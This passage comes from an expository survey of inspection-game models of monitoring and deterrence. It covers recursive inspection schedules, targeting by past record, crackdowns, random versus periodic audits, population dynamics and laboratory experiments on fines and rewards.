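The observer expects compliance but gets hidden violations. Deterring them requires 7 − 16q ≤ −4q, so q must be at least 0.583. Test errors alone raise this threshold by 0.107 and concealment alone by 0.10, but together they raise it by 0.333. Concealment halves a violator's risk of punishment without reducing a compliant agent's risk, so the difference between the two risks shrinks sharply.

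The observer cannot estimate these probabilities from ordinary inspection records. If 17 percent of inspections lead to an accusation, the error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 imply that 10 percent of agents violate openly, and that more than half of the accusations are false. But the same 17 percent would result if 23 percent of agents violated and concealed the violation. To distinguish these cases, the observer needs to re-examine a random sample of agents more thoroughly, including some whom the first inspection cleared.

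## Extending the model over time

Most of the models so far cover a single round. When the same agent and observer meet repeatedly, an inspection today can leave fewer for tomorrow, a violation can go on the agent's record, and each side can learn from what the other has done.

### A few inspections for many periods

The oldest model of this kind is in Dresher's 1962 RAND Corporation memorandum, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. An inspector may examine only a fixed number of events, such as seismic events that might be secret nuclear tests. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, presents the model as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler. The smuggler may make one run on any of several nights, knows how many inspections remain, and learns of each inspection as it happens.

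The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. The observer gets +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one, and 0 if the agent complies throughout. The agent's payoffs are the negatives of these. To solve the game, the modeller starts with the second period. If the observer has already used its inspection, the agent violates without being caught, and the observer gets −1. If the observer still has its inspection, the agent complies, and the observer gets 0. The modeller then enters these values in the table of the observer's payoffs for the first period.

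| | Agent complies now | Agent violates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer inspects now** | −1 | +1 |
| **Observer waits** | 0 | −1 |

Best responses in the table form a cycle, as in the one-round inspection game, so both sides randomise. If the observer inspects with probability q, its expected payoff is −q when the agent complies and q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 when the agent violates. The agent is indifferent when these are equal, at q = 1/3. If the agent violates with probability v, inspecting gives the observer 2v − 1 and waiting gives it −v. The observer is indifferent when these are equal, at v = 1/3. The observer's expected payoff, known as the value of the game, is −1/3.

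The observer saves its inspection for the second period two times out of three, because an unused inspection prevents a violation in that period. The observer is at a disadvantage largely because the agent sees the inspection. If the agent could not tell whether the observer had already inspected, the observer could choose either period with equal probability. A violation would then be as likely to fail as to succeed, and the value would rise to 0.

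Longer games can be solved the same way. With three periods and one inspection, inspecting now leaves two unguarded periods, worth −1 to the observer, and waiting leaves the two-period game just solved, worth −1/3. Replacing the 0 in the table with −1/3 gives q = 1/4 and a value of −1/2. This method is called recursion because each game's solution uses the solutions of shorter games.

| Periods | Inspections | Chance of inspection in the first period | Value to the observer |
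|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.43 | −0.14 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.22 | −0.55 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.41 | −0.18 |

An observer with three inspections for a year should therefore inspect in January with a probability of 22 percent, slightly less than the 25 percent of an even spread. With these payoffs, an observer with only one inspection should be twice as likely to use it in December as in each of the other months.

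### More than one violation

Dresher's agent violates either at most once or as often as possible. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) allows any number of intended violations, each with its own reward. For example, a state that diverts nuclear material may gain most from the last theft it needs to complete a bomb. The game ends when the observer catches a violation, but the agent keeps the gains from earlier ones.

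Von Stengel proves that the game can be solved recursively even though an observer who did not inspect cannot know how many violations have already succeeded. With three periods, one inspection and equal rewards, an agent who plans one violation commits it in the first period with probability 1/4, and one who plans two violates in that period with probability 5/12. The observer inspects with probability 1/4 in both cases. The observer can ignore the number of past violations only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to what that violation would have gained. With a flat penalty, the best inspection rate depends on the agent's past undetected violations.

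The rules for what follows a catch can also reverse the advice to save inspections. In another version, Ferguson and Melolidakis consider a firm that has a truckload of toxic waste to dispose of every day. Legal disposal costs half as much as getting caught dumping, and the game continues after a catch. With one inspection for twenty days, the inspector should use it on the first day with probability 1/2, compared with 1/21 in Dresher's game with the same payoffs. The probability is higher because dumping today does not affect what the firm can do tomorrow, so the firm only compares the expected cost of getting caught that day with the cost of legal disposal. An inspection probability of 1/2 makes the two equal on any day when an inspection remains.

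Commitment helps in these games too, but it cannot stop all violations. Suppose that in the two-period game even catching a violation costs the observer 0.5, because the treaty has failed. Without commitment, the agent violates at some point with probability 7/9, and the observer's expected payoff is −2/3. Von Stengel shows that an observer who can commit should announce the same inspection probabilities as before. The agent then complies for as long as any inspection remains, and violates only if the observer uses its inspection in the first period. This lowers the probability of a violation to 1/3 and raises the observer's expected payoff to −1/3. As an extension for treaties, von Stengel suggests that the observer commit to an inspection frequency, with a public draw in every period, so that it never runs out of inspections.

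### Monitoring that depends on the agent's record

An observer may also choose whom to inspect based on their past behavior. In 1988 Winston Harrington proposed a model of this kind to explain why American firms seemed to obey environmental rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) describes the model as one in which the agency divides firms into a good group and a bad group and inspects the bad group more often. A firm in the good group that is caught violating the rules moves to the bad group, and it can return only after an inspection finds it complying.

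The running example shows why this helps. Suppose the observer inspects 5 percent of the good group each period and moves the violators it catches to the bad group without fining them. It inspects 15 percent of the bad group, fines the violators it catches 40, and moves anyone it finds complying back to the good group. As before, each agent gains 10 from a violation and values each period at 0.9 times the one before.

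In the bad group, the expected penalty is 0.15 × 40 = 6, so violating is worth 4 more than complying in the current period, and in a one-round model the agent would violate. But an agent in the good group can violate at little risk, so being there is worth 83.9 over time, compared with 48.2 for complying in the bad group. Complying gives the agent a 15 percent chance of moving to the good group next period, which is worth 0.9 × 0.15 × (83.9 − 48.2) = 4.8. This is more than the 4 it gives up, so the agent complies.

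In one case from *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006), firms in the bad group should pay 200 to comply even though the expected penalty for violating is only 150. Complying while in the bad group gives a firm a 45 percent chance each period of returning to the good group, so its long-run cost is about 877, compared with 1,500 if it violates in every period.

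The mechanism can work even where a one-round model rules out deterrence. If the law caps the fine at 8, violating is profitable in a single round even when inspection is certain. With inspection rates of 5 percent in the good group and 50 percent in the bad one, agents in the bad group still comply, because they want to leave it.

In both cases, agents in the "good" group violate and those in the "bad" group comply. Friesen points out that the scheme gives no advantage to an observer who wants everyone to comply all the time. An agent who always complies bears the same cost in either group, and so has no reason to fear a transfer. Agents in the good group will comply only if the expected penalty there is at least as large as the gain from violating, as in the one-round model.

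Moving agents by their record does not always minimize inspections either. With the 40 fine, agents spend a quarter of their time in the bad group, and the observer inspects 7.5 percent of all agents each period. Half of these inspections are in the good group and serve only to find agents to move. Friesen finds that the observer should instead move agents into the bad group at random and inspect nobody in the good group. If it moves 5 percent of the good group each period, the agents' incentives and the compliance rate stay the same, while inspections fall to 3.75 percent. Without groups, a committed observer could get a quarter of agents to comply by announcing a different random quarter each period and inspecting them at the one-round threshold of 25 percent, which amounts to inspecting 6.25 percent of all agents. For high compliance targets or large gains from violating, Friesen's scheme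 is no longer feasible and the observer has to use records again.

Both designs require the observer to commit to them. Without commitment, the observer in the running example would rather inspect the good group, where everyone violates, than the bad group, where it finds nothing. False alarms also cause problems. Cason and Gangadharan discuss a scheme by Joseph Greenberg that adds a third group for habitual offenders, which nobody can leave. It greatly reduces violations when inspections are accurate. But if inspections sometimes accuse compliant firms, every firm eventually ends up in the third group, and the agency has to inspect all of them every period.

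*Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation of Harrington's puzzle, in which the agency tolerates violations in some contexts to get more compliance in others. In Harrington's model, a regulator that ignores a known violation loses part of the threat that makes firms comply, but in the dealing model it may be ignoring the violation in exchange for the firm's compliance elsewhere.

### Concentrating inspections, and saying where

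An observer with too few inspections to deter everyone can concentrate them on some places, periods or people. Suppose it can inspect 10 percent of agents in the running example. If it spreads the inspections evenly, q is 0.10 for everyone and all of them violate. If it announces that it will confine inspections to a particular 40 percent of agents, q is 0.25 for that group and they comply, while the rest still violate. If the observer has enough inspections to make q 0.25 everywhere, it should spread them and keep the locations secret.

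Edward Lazear argued in 2006 that announcing where the police will be, or what a school test will cover, removes the incentive to obey the speed limit on other roads or study other topics, but is worth doing when secrecy would spread the incentive so thinly that people ignored it. Jan Eeckhout, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd generalised the argument in 2010 to explain police crackdowns, in which the police publicly single out some times or groups for heavy monitoring even though these are no different from the rest.

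Whether crackdowns or an even spread of monitoring works better depends on how compliance rises with q. Crackdowns work better where each increase in q adds more compliance than the last, as happens just below a threshold that most agents share, while an even spread works better where each increase adds less. Suppose half of agents gain 10 from a violation and the other half gain 2, so that a q of 0.05 deters only the second half. An observer who can inspect 5 percent of agents gets 50 percent compliance by spreading inspections evenly, but only 20 percent by concentrating them on a fifth of agents at a q of 0.25.

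*Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* finds a similar condition for inspections that can miss a violation. The model has two parties to inspect and is motivated by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. If each extra unit of effort raises the chance of detection by more than the last, the inspector should put all its effort into one party chosen at random. If each extra unit adds less, it should divide its effort between the two.

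Concentrating enforcement can deter more violations if the observer sees who is violating but can't punish them all. The tax office that could audit only 10 of 100 taxpayers got them all to pay by committing to audit those who refused in a set order. However, taxpayers near the bottom of the list had to trust the reasoning of everyone above them.

An observer with several years to act does not need that trust. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) recommends dynamic concentration, in which the observer focuses on some offenders until they comply, then uses the freed capacity to take on more. In the first year, the tax office can limit its audits to 39 named taxpayers. Each would face at least a 26 percent risk of audit for refusing to pay, even if all 39 refused, so they pay. The office adds another 39 in the second year and the remaining 22 in the third.

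A temporary increase in capacity can have the same lasting effect. If the office could carry out 26 audits a year for just one year, everyone would pay. It could then return to 10 audits, because any small group of refusers would be certain to be audited. People would keep paying as long as no more than 40 refused at once.

### Regular or random visits

A regular schedule is a poor deterrent when a violation leaves no trace. If an inspector checks tickets every fourth day, passengers ride without paying on the other three. Inspecting each day with 25 percent probability takes the same number of inspections on average and deters fare dodging every day.

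When a violation leaves a lasting trace, such as an illegal extension to a building, regular visits can deter it at any time, but fewer random visits may be enough. Suppose an agent gains 10 at once from a violation, any later inspection leads to a penalty of 40, and the agent again values each period at 0.9 of the one before. Under a regular schedule, the best moment to violate is just after a visit. If visits come every 14 periods, the penalty then comes 13 periods later and is equivalent to a penalty of 40 × 0.9¹³ = 10.2 today, which is just enough to deter the agent. Random visits have the same effect with a probability of 3.3 percent per period, or one visit in 30 periods on average. This is because the chance of an early visit adds more to the expected penalty than the chance of a very late one takes away, since a distant penalty counts for little.

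Ian Ball and Jan Knoepfle show that this advantage can disappear when the agent's behaviour also affects how long the relationship lasts. In their model, an employer inspects a worker on a long project and fires the worker for shirking. The project ends with either a breakthrough or a breakdown. Random inspections are best if work mainly prevents breakdowns, and periodic ones are best if it mainly speeds up breakthroughs. This is because effort changes how the worker weighs an early dismissal against a late one, which determines whether uncertainty about the inspection date makes shirking less attractive.

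Another reason for regular visits is that the observer may want information for its own sake. Felipe Varas, Iván Marinovic and Andrzej Skrzypacz (2020) model a regulator that inspects a firm both to learn the quality of its products and to give it a reason to maintain that quality. If the regulator mainly wants to know the quality, it should inspect at fixed intervals, because random timing sometimes puts two inspections close together and the regulator learns little from the second. If it mainly wants to motivate the firm, it should inspect at random, with the same chance of a visit at every moment, so that the firm never knows it is safe from inspection.

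### Populations that circle the equilibrium

The agents and observers described so far work out their best strategies in advance. If they instead adjust gradually to what has worked well, they may never reach the mixed equilibrium of the inspection game. Suppose people copy others who are doing better, and switch faster when the difference in payoff is larger. In the running example, agents violate more whenever q is below 0.25, and observers inspect more whenever v is above 0.20. Starting with v at 0.40 and q at 0.25, the two populations go through the following stages.

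| Violation probability | Monitoring probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.25 | Inspections find many violations, so monitoring rises and violations fall |
| 0.20 | 0.35 | Violating still loses money, so violations keep falling, and monitoring starts to fall too |
| 0.07 | 0.25 | Inspections cost more than they bring in, so monitoring keeps falling, and violations start to rise |
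| 0.20 | 0.17 | Violating pays, so violations keep rising, and monitoring starts to rise too |

Both populations then return to the starting point and repeat the cycle. Over a full cycle they average v = 0.20 and q = 0.25, but neither settles at its average. Payoff irrelevance therefore still holds for the averages, but a few years of data could show violations rising or falling after a change in the penalty, depending on the stage of the cycle.

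The result depends on how people adjust. If a small share of each population switches to its current best response in each period, instead of copying others, the path spirals in to the equilibrium. Tsebelis expected players who switch to whichever action currently has the higher payoff to reach the equilibrium frequencies. They do under best-response adjustment, but when people copy others, only the average frequencies match the equilibrium.

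Cycles have larger consequences in a small population. In the example above, v falls to 0.07 at its lowest, which in a group of twenty agents is one or two violators. If they happen to stop at the same time, nobody is left to copy, and violations end. Ishikawa and Fontanari study finite populations of citizens and inspectors in which chance eventually eliminates some strategies. They find that high penalties are very effective at suppressing crime, because the penalties change the cycle so that criminals are more likely to disappear.

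The running example illustrates how this can happen. Suppose the populations are at the old equilibrium when the penalty doubles to 80. Violating now loses money at the current rate of monitoring, and under the same adjustment rule v falls to about 1 percent before monitoring drops enough for it to recover. In a large population, v later overshoots to 63 percent and still averages 20 percent over the cycle. In a population of fifty, however, 1 percent is less than one person, so there may be no violators left to start the recovery.

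Ishikawa and Fontanari also find that light penalties suppress crime and that the risk of crime is highest at intermediate penalties. This may be because, when the penalty is only just above the gain from crime, committing a crime and obeying the law are equally good for citizens only if nearly every inspector inspects. Chance can then easily eliminate the few inspectors who don't inspect, and once every inspector inspects, citizens do better by obeying the law. When there are far fewer inspectors than citizens, the outcome depends on whether the initial crime rate is above or below the rate at which inspecting and not inspecting are equally good for inspectors, which is 20 percent in the running example. The penalty and the gain from crime then have no effect on the outcome.

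These findings restore the deterrent effect of penalties only if people imitate each other and a strategy that has died out does not come back. Violations can start again if even a few people occasionally try one that nobody around them is committing, or if newcomers arrive. The model is therefore more convincing for a workplace or a village than for the drivers of a large country.

### Observers who plan ahead or are slow to change

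The observers in these cycles react only to current payoffs. Andreozzi, who showed that rewarding the police can increase crime, has also studied inspectors who consider future payoffs. In the running example, such an observer can do much better by keeping q slightly above 0.25 whatever agents do. Once v has fallen to 0.07, an inspection brings in 0.70 on average and costs 2. An observer who considers only current payoffs would then inspect less, but one who looks ahead accepts the loss because violations would rise again if inspections fell.

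If agents adjust to the monitoring they experience, v falls towards zero under a patient observer, whose payoff approaches the −0.50 it would get from commitment. A short-sighted observer averages −4 over a full cycle. The patient observer does not need a binding promise, because agents respond to what it does, not what it says. Like a committed observer, it can also inspect less when the penalty rises and still keep agents honest.

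An observer may also keep inspecting because stopping is expensive. *Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2015) models a regulator that pays whenever it starts or stops inspecting, for example because it must retrain staff or learn about a new market. The regulator faces a new firm each period, and firms know only when past convictions occurred. A conviction leads to several periods in which firms offend less or not at all, whereas without switching costs the one-round equilibrium would repeat every period.

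Offending has to stay low for a while after a conviction because the regulator will pay the cost of stopping inspections only if it expects few convictions in the near future. A conviction reveals that the regulator was inspecting, but if firms were sure it still was, none of them would offend, and the regulator would want to stop. In equilibrium, it stops often enough after a conviction for the next firm's estimate of q to be back at its usual level, which would be 0.25 in the running example. If firms differ in how much they gain from offending, their estimate of q does rise after a conviction, and it falls gradually as time passes without another.

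In this model, a heavier penalty reduces offending in the short run but raises its long-run average. The regulator inspects less often, as in the one-round game, so there are fewer convictions and fewer of the quiet periods that follow them. Dilmé and Garrett note that this prediction is sensitive to the details of the model. It also depends on the regulator wanting convictions. In an extension, they consider a regulator that cares about deterrence itself, which may inspect because it expects a conviction to keep other firms honest for a time.

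### What an agent learns when nothing happens

Firms in that model see only convictions. An agent may also notice that nobody has inspected it for a long time and wonder whether the observer still can. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) distinguishes a missed audit, in which no inspector comes, from a clean audit, in which an inspector comes and finds nothing. An outsider could easily confuse the two because neither produces a finding, but they have opposite effects on what the agent believes.

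Suppose the agent in the running example thinks the observer is equally likely to be well staffed, inspecting half the time, or short-staffed, inspecting 5 percent of the time. The agent estimates q at 0.275, so it complies.

| What the agent has seen | Chance that the observer is short of staff | Estimate of q | Best act in a single period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 0.275 | comply |
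| One missed audit | 66% | 0.21 | violate |
| Three missed audits | 87% | 0.11 | violate |
| One clean audit | 9% | 0.46 | comply |

In Lukyanov's full model, a well-staffed inspector can also choose how hard to try. After enough missed audits, agents who are willing to violate do so, and the inspector tries as hard as it can because violations are likely. This effort does not restore deterrence, because the agent doubts that the inspector can act at all. Lukyanov calls this combination a capacity trap. A clean audit can end the trap because it shows that the inspector can act and suggests that the agent may be honest. The possibility that the agent is honest can also reduce the inspector's reason to keep trying.

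The result requires that both sides see every audit and that even a well-staffed inspector who makes little effort audits more often than a short-staffed one. Detection also ends the relationship, which makes a patient agent more cautious than the table suggests. In a numerical example, Lukyanov proves that 61 missed audits in a row are enough to produce the trap when the agent and the inspector value each period at half the one before, and that 575 are enough when they value it at 0.9 of the one before. These are upper limits, too high to predict when an actual firm would start to violate the rules, and the trap may begin much earlier.

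The model suggests that an observer with limited resources should use them to keep up audits when inspectors are short-staffed. Lukyanov compares two systems that start with the same average audit rate. After a run of missed audits, the agent's estimate of q stays higher under the system whose short-staffed inspectors can still carry out a reasonable number of audits, even if its best-staffed inspectors carry out fewer than the other system's.

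### Testing an agent of unknown type

Sometimes the observer needs to learn about the agent. An employer, for example, may want to know whether a new worker is conscientious before making the job permanent. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an observer who can hire the agent, dismiss the agent, or pay to continue probation with tests. A good agent always makes an effort, and a bad one can imitate a good one at a cost.

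If a test makes shirking risky enough to deter the bad agent, that agent works hard throughout the probation, and the results no longer distinguish the two types. This observer therefore has to keep its tests weak enough that a bad agent still shirks.

Suppose that being hired is worth 1 to the agent, being dismissed is worth −1, and imitating a good agent lowers its payoff by 1.6 a year. A bad agent whose current prospects are worth 0 would lose 1 if dismissed. A test that detects shirking 1.6 times a year on average therefore creates an expected loss of 1.6 a year, and this is the highest detection rate the observer can use before the agent starts to imitate. If the agent's prospects improve to 0.5, it would lose 1.5 if dismissed, and the limit falls to about 1.1 a year. For a test that detects good work, the same improvement raises the limit from 1.6 to 3.2 a year, because a bad agent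 gains less from passing when it is closer to being hired.

Cetemen and Dilmé find that the observer should almost always look for only one kind of evidence at a time. It looks for failures when a bad agent's prospects are poor and for successes when they are good. In equilibrium, an agent who enters probation eventually gets the right decision, but a search for successes identifies good agents sooner and leaves bad ones on probation longer, while a search for failures does the reverse. If imitation is easy and probation is burdensome, useful tests are not worthwhile, and the observer decides immediately based on what it already believes.

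These results assume that the observer cannot commit to future tests. An observer that can commit should keep the same test throughout probation, even once it is nearly certain of the agent's type and would prefer to drop the test. Similarly, a tax office that has committed to an audit policy keeps auditing taxpayers it knows to be honest.

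## Checking the models against what people do

The models predict different effects from a heavier penalty, so researchers can test them by raising the penalty. The table shows what happens in three versions of the running example when the penalty doubles from 40 to 80.

| Model | Violations | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, with q fixed at 0.20 | fall from 100% to 0 | stays at 20% |
| Simultaneous game, two choices each | stay at 20% | falls from 25% to 12.5% |
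| Simultaneous game, continuous choices | scale falls from 0.50 to 0.40 | intensity falls from 0.25 to 0.16 |

To tell these models apart, a study has to measure what both sides do and leave the observer free to respond. Crime statistics rarely allow this. Police record only the violations they learn about, so if recorded crime falls after a penalty increases, people may be offending less or police may be looking less. In a laboratory, researchers can count every violation, including those that nobody inspects.

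### Thieves and inspectors in the laboratory

In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 people play an inspection game at the University of Leipzig, making 5,880 decisions. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Over the next 30 rounds, half of them could steal from one another and the other half were inspectors, with new random groups each round. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Inspectors gave up 5 points to inspect and received 10 if they caught a thief. A caught thief was fined 6 points in 15 of the rounds and 25 points in the other 15. Half the sessions began with the lower fine and half with the higher one.

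In equilibrium, people steal half the time (5/10) under either fine, while inspections fall from 83 percent (5/6) to 20 percent (5/25). The observed ranges in the table cover the middle half of the rounds under each fine.

| | Light fine | Heavy fine |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, predicted | 50% | 50% |
| Theft, light fine first | 54–66% | 33–46% |
| Theft, heavy fine first | 64–72% | 44–52% |
| Inspections, predicted | 83% | 20% |
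| Inspections, light fine first | 48–56% | 31–40% |
| Inspections, heavy fine first | 54–64% | 42–56% |

The heavier fine reduced both theft and inspections. Going by the midpoints of the ranges, theft fell by about 20 percentage points in both sets of sessions. Inspections fell by 10 to 17 points, far less than the predicted 63. The fixed-q model is therefore wrong about the inspectors, who responded to the fine, and the equilibrium prediction is wrong about the thieves. The continuous game cannot explain these results, though the pattern is similar, because each player had only two choices.

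Participants responded to their incentives, but much less sharply than they would have if they had always played a best response. In the sessions that began with the light fine, inspectors looked about 52 percent of the time under that fine. The expected fine was then about 3 points, so stealing was profitable, yet people chose not to steal about 40 percent of the time. Under the heavy fine, the expected fine was about 9 points and stealing was unprofitable, but people still stole about 40 percent of the time.

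*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) reports a later experiment, with 200 participants, that changed the inspectors' incentives instead. The simultaneous game predicts that stronger incentives to inspect will reduce theft and leave inspections unchanged. Theft did fall, which supports Tsebelis's advice to change the observer's payoffs, but inspections also rose. Rauhut calls the effect of one side's incentives on the other side's behaviour a "strategic incentive effect", and the effect on its own behaviour an "own incentive effect". Payoff irrelevance allows only the first, but both effects appeared in both experiments.

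### Mistakes, or differences between people?

Rauhut and Junker used simulations to test whether limited rationality could explain their results. Each simulated player tracked how often opponents had stolen or inspected and, apart from a random element, chose the best response to that frequency. The players did not reason about their opponents' payoffs.

In one version, the random element distorts a player's estimate of what the other side will do. If the estimate is entirely random, a potential thief guesses q at random between 0 and 1 and steals if the guess is below the gain divided by the fine. The potential thief then steals 83 percent of the time under the light fine and 20 percent under the heavy one, while the fine does not affect inspections. Players who know nothing about their opponents thus behave, on average, as the single-agent model predicts. In the other version, the random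 element distorts the whole comparison of payoffs, so a completely random potential thief steals half the time and a completely random inspector inspects half the time.

The second version fitted the data well when the random element had about half the weight, while the first did not fit at any weight. Inspectors whose choices are partly random look too rarely under the light fine and too often under the heavy one, so potential thieves steal more under the light fine. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people's rationality is limited, not because they are rational.

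That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. They acknowledge that their results depend on the kind of noise they chose. People who make no mistakes could also behave in much the same way if they differ in how they feel about stealing and inspecting. Suppose some people feel guilty about theft and others enjoy it, so that its real value is spread evenly between −7 and 17 points instead of being 5 for everyone. Suppose also that some inspectors like catching thieves, so that the real cost of an inspection is spread evenly between 0 and 10. In equilibrium, 57 percent steal and 57 percent inspect under the light fine, and both figures fall to 35 percent under the heavy one. These rates are close to those in the sessions that began with the light fine.

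If deterrence depends on mistakes, it could fade as people gain experience, and payoff irrelevance would return, but it should persist if it depends on lasting differences between people. Rauhut and Junker found that some participants stole or inspected consistently more than others, which fits lasting differences.

An experiment in which participants had no opponent to predict also gives good evidence that people make mistakes. Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's scheme, which puts agents with a bad record in a group that it inspects more often, on 114 students at Purdue University. A computer inspected the students with probabilities it announced in advance. In the bad group, it inspected half the time and fined violators 300, and complying could cost 200. An agent it found complying had either a 10 percent or a 90 percent chance of returning to the good group.

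Agents in the bad group should always violate with a 10 percent chance of return and never with a 90 percent chance, but the actual violation rate fell only from 49 to 37 percent. When complying cost 375, violating was the better policy at either chance of return, yet violations still fell from 81 to 64 percent as the chance rose. Strong moral principles are an unlikely explanation, because every participant violated at least a third of the time and complied at least 15 percent of the time. Cason and Gangadharan also found that risk aversion did not explain the results.

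They explain the pattern with a model in which people make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The probability of choosing a strategy with expected utility U is proportional to

exp(U/μ),

where μ measures how noisy the choice is. When μ is close to zero, people almost always choose the best strategy, and when it is very large they choose at random. In the running example with q fixed at 0.20, doubling the penalty lowers the value of violating from +2 to −6. With μ = 5, violations fall from 60 to 23 percent instead of from 100 percent to none.

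If the agent and the observer make noisy best responses, a heavier penalty reduces both violations and monitoring, even when each player has only two choices. With μ = 5 for each player, doubling the penalty lowers violations from 14 to 1 percent and monitoring from 47 to 41 percent. A modeller who wants to predict laboratory behaviour should therefore try noisy best responses in place of exact ones before abandoning the game.

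Field evidence suggests that regulators use records as Harrington proposed. Cason and Gangadharan describe a 1998 study in which Eric Helland found that inspectors visited American pulp and paper mills more often for one or two quarters after discovering a violation. A 2004 study of Canadian petroleum storage sites found that inspections deterred later violations, but only slightly.

### When the same two people keep meeting

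The participants in Leipzig met new opponents each round, but an employer deals with the same employee repeatedly and can often reward or punish as it sees fit.

Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, compared fines for agents who break a rule with bonuses for agents who keep it. They note that standard game theory predicts that fines reduce non-compliance and bonuses increase it. As shown earlier, the simultaneous game predicts this if the observer collects the fines and pays the bonuses, because payoff irrelevance then fails. Fines did reduce non-compliance in their experiment, so this result is not evidence against the simultaneous game.

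*Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2016) reports a second experiment, in which 178 people at the University of Nottingham played in fixed pairs for at least 70 rounds. Each round, the employee chose whether to work, which cost 15 points, and the employer chose whether to inspect, which also cost 15. The employee earned a wage of 20 unless an inspection found that the employee had shirked. If each round were a separate game, in equilibrium employers would inspect 75 percent of the time and employees would shirk 75 percent of the time.

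In some versions, the employer could also spend up to 5 points at the end of a round to punish or reward the employee. Each point spent changed the employee's earnings by 3. An employer who cared only about their own earnings in the current round would never spend any points this way, so the option should change nothing.

| What the employer could do | Rounds with an inspection | Rounds with shirking |
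|---|---|---|
| Inspect only | 70% | 46% |
| Punish after an inspection | 56% | 29% |
| Punish at any time | 55% | 29% |
| Reward after an inspection | 76% | 29% |
| Reward at any time | 32% | 15% |

Even without punishments or rewards, employees shirked much less than the one-round equilibrium predicts. At a shirking rate of 46 percent, an inspection saved the employer an average of 9.2 points in wages but cost 15, so employers lost points on average by inspecting. Employers may have accepted the loss to discourage shirking in later rounds, as a patient observer would. The repeated game also has equilibria in which the employee shirks only occasionally.

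The option to punish reduced shirking to 29 percent, but punishment itself had little visible effect. When employers could punish only after an inspection, employees who received the maximum punishment shirked in 48 percent of the following rounds, compared with 50 percent for those who were caught but not punished. Nosenzo and colleagues suggest that the threat of punishment accounted for most of the reduction. These figures are not conclusive, since employers may have punished the most persistent shirkers.

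Rewards worked best when the employer did not need to inspect first. Employers rewarded 95 percent of the employees who worked without being inspected, and usually gave the maximum. Both shirking and inspections fell by more than half. Rewards and punishments both raised the pair's combined earnings, but the employer kept the whole increase from punishments and shared the increase from rewards with the employee. A one-round model would leave out these effects, so it is a poor guide to relationships in which each side can respond to how the other has behaved.

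### What people infer from a heavier sanction

Players in a repeated game can learn how often their opponents inspect. Outside the laboratory, people often know the penalty for an offence but not the monitoring rate, so a heavier penalty might change their estimate of q. They might raise it if they think the penalty shows that the authorities take the offence seriously and are monitoring more, or lower it if they think the penalty is a cheap substitute for monitoring.

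Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, measured these estimates directly in an online experiment with 675 people in groups of three. Each group had 1,500 points, worth almost €9, which would go to the German Red Cross unless the agent took them. The observer chose a detection probability from five options between 25 and 85 percent, at a cost that rose from 75 to 750 points. The sanction could be 100, 700, 1,300 or 1,900 points. An agent who took the donation and was detected lost the 1,500 points and also paid the sanction.

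Each agent estimated the detection probability for each of the four possible sanctions, and could earn 2,000 points for a correct estimate. The agent then learned which sanction applied, but not the detection probability. The groups differed in who set the sanction. In a hierarchy, the third member set it, and the observer saw it before choosing the detection probability. In a centralised arrangement, the observer chose both. In the remaining groups, a computer drew the sanction at random.

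| | Hierarchy | Centralised | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sanction | 435 | 578 | 1,081 |
| Monitoring under heavier sanctions | higher | higher | no clear difference |
| Average change in agents' estimates from the lowest to the highest sanction | +2.5 points | +3.0 points | −5.3 points |
| Estimates that were exactly right | 42% | 32% | 28% |

Observers earned nothing for catching anyone, and nobody received the points taken as a sanction. An observer who cared only about money would always have chosen the cheapest option, a 25 percent chance of detection. At that rate, taking the donation carried an expected loss of at most 0.25 × (1,500 + 1,900) = 850 points, so an agent who cared only about money would have taken it whatever the sanction. Observers who paid for more monitoring must have had other motives, such as protecting the donation or wanting to punish a thief.

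Friehe and colleagues argue that a heavier sanction affects such an observer in two opposite ways. Fewer agents will take the money, which makes monitoring less useful, but the observer may place more value on punishing those who are caught. The second effect is probably stronger when a person has chosen the sanction, because the choice suggests that the offence matters. This could explain why monitoring did not rise with the sanction when a computer drew it.

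The evidence that observers responded to the sanction is weaker than it appears from the statistical tests. In the centralised groups, the same person chose both the sanction and the level of monitoring, so people who cared more about theft may have set both high. The hierarchy is a better test because observers were matched with sanction setters at random. Monitoring there rose clearly only at the two heaviest sanctions, which were used in only 11 of the 77 groups, with the heaviest used in just one.

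Agents' average estimate of monitoring barely changed with the size of the sanction, but individual agents differed a lot. About 34 percent expected more monitoring with a heavier sanction, 33 percent expected less, 20 percent expected no change, and the rest showed no pattern. Estimates were not much more accurate when the same person controlled both sanction and monitoring, although a heavy sanction should then have been the clearest signal. The average error was 33 to 38 percentage points, depending on the arrangement.

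Agents nevertheless responded strongly to the sanction itself. Among agents in the hierarchy who expected a fairly low probability of detection, an estimated 74 percent took the donation at the lowest sanction, compared with 48, 32 and 39 percent at the three higher ones. For a given sanction, the share of agents who took the donation did not clearly depend on who had set the sanction.

These results fit poorly with an equilibrium model, which requires agents' expectations to match what observers do. Observers monitored more when someone had chosen a heavier sanction, but agents' average estimate of monitoring barely changed. In the inspection game, by contrast, a heavier penalty reduces monitoring. The experiment does not refute payoff irrelevance, however, because that result assumes that the observer gains from catching the agent and usually that players have had time to learn. In this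 experiment, each group played once and saw no results until the end.

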